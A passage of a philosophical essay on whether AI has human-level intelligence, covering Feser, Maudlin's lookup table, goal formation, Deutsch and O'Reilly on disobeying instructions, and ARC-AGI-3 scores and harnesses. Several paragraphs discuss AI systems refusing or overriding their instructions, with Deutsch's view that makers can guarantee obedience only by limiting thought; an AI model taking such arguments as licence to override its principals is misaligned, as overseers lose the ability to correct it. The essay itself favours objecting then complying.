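In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, published in Catholic World Report, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive task" usually just means a task that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad to distinguish intelligence from mimicry, just as a definition of gold as a yellowish metal would cover pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another, and skills such as mathematics and language follow from it.

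The charge of circularity is only partly fair, since Chen and colleagues also list the kinds of task they mean. Feser is right that performance alone doesn't settle whether something is mimicry, but he thinks the design of computers does. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, and that this shows they are mimicking intelligence, just as sleight of hand shows that stage magicians aren't doing real magic. But an imitation can sometimes be the real thing. A machine that imitates a person adding up a bill gives a real total, although one that imitates a storm produces no rain. Feser would have to show that intelligence is more like the storm. His own definition of intelligence also gives (3) little direct support, because it requires reasoning but doesn't mention revising methods or goals. Still, a being that could reason from "the post was late"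 to "this list is unfair" would have much of the clerk's ability.

*Turing cycles*, a short critique of the commentary, denies that the question has a single answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI may have it in one sense and not in another. If that is right, it is more useful to ask what a system without the clerk's ability would get wrong than whether intelligence requires that ability. A system that can't make local revisions will misapply its methods whenever conditions change. One that never questions its final standard might go wrong much less often, if that standard is good.

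### A table with an answer for everything

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected at Daily Nous that even perfect performance wouldn't be enough for intelligence. His example is an enormous table that lists every possible typed conversation with a sensible next reply beside each. A machine like the one Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) would find the conversation so far and type the reply beside it. In principle the table could handle any task that people can do through a keyboard, but Maudlin says nobody would consider it in the least intelligent, only the people who wrote it.

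The table would also pass the housing test. It needs only one row for each of the test's four versions, and more rows would cover more variations. This is a problem for the idea that a system acts for a reason if its method changes exactly when the reason does, because the full table's replies also change exactly when the reason does. Varying the facts gives good evidence about a system only if we can rule out that somebody stored the answers.

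A lookup table with a reply to every possible message would be too large to build. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table but thinks its size is irrelevant. He argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large such a system has to be is an open question, and that language models show it can be smaller than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he set out to show. A system far too small to store all its answers has to work many of them out. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same last-digit feature for a sum and for a journal's date, whereas a table would have unrelated entries for the two.

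Maudlin also defends asking for more evidence of intelligence from machines than from people. We can recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but we would look harder if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. He says we attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think that they produce their behaviour in a way suitably similar to ours. This standard is reasonable for machines, and it makes it more important to study what happens inside a network, which can provide evidence for intelligence as well as against it.

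The table never revises anything, but this does not support (3), because the machine could revise its table and be no more intelligent than before. Suppose that after each complaint it replaced the entry it had used with one from a second list. It would then be changing its own procedure in response to criticism, yet a larger table that never changed could give the same replies, just as a fixed interpreter can reproduce the behavior of a program that rewrites itself.

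The table doesn't work out its reply from how the late post bears on the purpose of the rule, and rewriting itself every minute wouldn't change that. AIXItl and the attention layer that fits a line to two examples do work out their answers, though they follow fixed rules. The example of the table therefore supports requiring the right kind of process. An objector who thinks this process has to include noticing when one's method has failed needs a separate argument.

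### Forming goals and disobeying them

One such argument appears in the Leiter Reports discussion *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, where a contributor starts from the idea that we call a response intelligent only in relation to a goal. A calculator's goals come entirely from its user, so its intelligence is borrowed. General intelligence, the contributor argues, involves competence in new, open-ended situations where nobody has specified the task, so a system has to come up with possible goals and judge which are worth pursuing. If it can't, the general intelligence belongs to whoever chooses which of its abilities to use.

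The argument is right that open-ended situations require forming new goals. Suppose the clerk arrives to find water coming through the ceiling, and her instructions don't cover floods. She decides to move the paper forms first and then telephone the families who have appointments. Nobody gave her these goals, but she chose them to serve the office's purpose, which she didn't choose. The argument therefore shows that a general intelligence must be able to form goals and judge them by some standard, but not that it must create that standard itself.

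Another contributor to Leiter Reports replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals, keep track of them and return to them after reaching a dead end. The contributor also mentioned research on "autotelic" agents, which develop their own goals, and suggested that companies avoid this in their products because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk. But a program could develop new goals simply by picking them at random. According to the argument from open-ended situations, a system needs good judgement about which goals matter, and one that invented goals without it would be no better at dealing with the flood.

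The physicist David Deutsch defends a much stronger version of (3), most directly in his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them. He argues that an ordinary AI program searches for whatever best meets the criteria it was given, whereas a person can decide that the criteria are wrong. Any criterion may turn out to be mistaken, so a mind that could never change its criteria would be closed to some ideas and therefore wouldn't be general. A system that can consider any idea can also consider the idea that its instructions are bad, so its makers can guarantee its obedience only by limiting what it can think. Deutsch still thinks machines could be generally intelligent, because he believes a suitable program could do everything a human mind does, even on an ordinary computer with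 fixed hardware.

Nobody can replace all their criteria at once, so Deutsch's argument must be that no criterion may be permanently exempt from revision. AIXI fails this requirement because it will never revise the value it places on reward. This restricts what AIXI values, but it probably doesn't close AIXI to any idea about how the world works. AIXI considers every computable account of its observations, and it would adopt a strange new physics as soon as that predicted better than the old one.

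Deutsch could answer that predicting isn't explaining. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that can predict the outcome of any experiment but can't explain it. If engineers showed it the design of a spaceship, it could tell them that the ship would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent this. They would still need explanations to improve the design. This is a strong reason to deny that such an oracle is generally intelligent, but less clearly a reason to deny that AIXI is, since AIXI plans as well as predicts and could find a better design if it were rewarded for one. Deutsch's and Hutter's approaches differ on whether a search over all programs could find designs without explaining anything.

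O'Reilly's *Intelligence and Comprehension* reaches a similar conclusion from everyday cases of disobedience. It argues that intelligence includes the ability to decide not to sit when someone says "sit". A child who won't do her homework because she has to practise the flute for a concert has understood the instruction, while a dog that fails to do its homework has not. The child's refusal shows understanding only because she has a reason for it, since a broken machine also fails to obey. The argument also fails to distinguish seeing that an instruction is wrong from refusing to follow it, though someone can do the first without the second. If the office's computer rejected every list that wasn't in order of arrival, the clerk would be no less intelligent, because she would still know that the list was unfair and could tell her manager. Petrov needed intelligence to see that the alarm was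 probably false, but he also needed courage to report it as a malfunction. A machine that noticed a bad instruction, objected and then complied would lack the courage or the permission to refuse, which is no reason to deny that it has general intelligence.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark consists of 135 turn-based game environments with no stated rules or goals. Players have to experiment, work out the goal, and carry out a plan. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all the environments. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*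 (2026) adds that a model sees each frame and its current level but isn't told how it will be scored.

A model's score on each level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 20 actions and the model took 40, the model gets only 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 60% of the games, and a typical person would score below 100% too.

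First reports put the best score at launch at 0.37%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives a later figure of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores then rose within months:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official at the time | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official at the time | 7.78% |
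| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official at the time | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | Not stated | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The weights are the same in both, so Astra's higher score comes from reusing more of its earlier work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced the AGI era based on the higher score. The Standard scaffold allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. The November result comes from ARC Prize's *Results*,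 which also lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. That list apparently includes runs with the adapter, since it gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, so the November figures are probably not comparable with 62.7%.

A player who does well in these games has to guess how a game works, test the guess and drop it quickly if it proves wrong. Because the score is squared, persisting with a failing method lowers it sharply. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Astra described the games as compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. This is strong evidence that a system with fixed weights can devise a method for an unfamiliar task and correct it as evidence comes in. Descartes thought a machine's fixed arrangement of parts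 ruled out this kind of adaptability.

His argument does apply to hand-built strategies. When people wrote a scaffold specifically for one known environment, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

Training on similar puzzles might account for some of the later progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public. It also reports results from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have been recalling similar games rather than learning from this one. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Later models may have had the same advantage, which would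 make their scores weaker evidence of revision, since the scores could reflect recall instead.

ARC Prize records models' reasoning along with their moves. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the written reasoning of two models that had scored below 1% with a winning strategy for each game, to find where they went wrong. Researchers could go further with a model that plays well by planting a false rule in the notes it carries forward and checking whether its moves change to match. Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in chains of thought in a similar way.

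The benchmark can't show whether a model can revise a standard. ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, but this means identifying a state to aim for when the game gives few rewards. The designers decided in advance what counts as winning, and the player only has to discover it. Players get no credit for deciding that another outcome is more worthwhile. A player given no instructions can also easily tell that there is something to work out, whereas the clerk had a rule that had worked the day before, and a list in order of arrival would have looked normal.

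A game closer to her case would state a rule and its purpose. For several levels, following the rule would serve that purpose. Then conditions would change so that following the rule still raised the score but defeated the purpose. A model that gave up points to serve the purpose would be doing something ARC-AGI-3 penalises.
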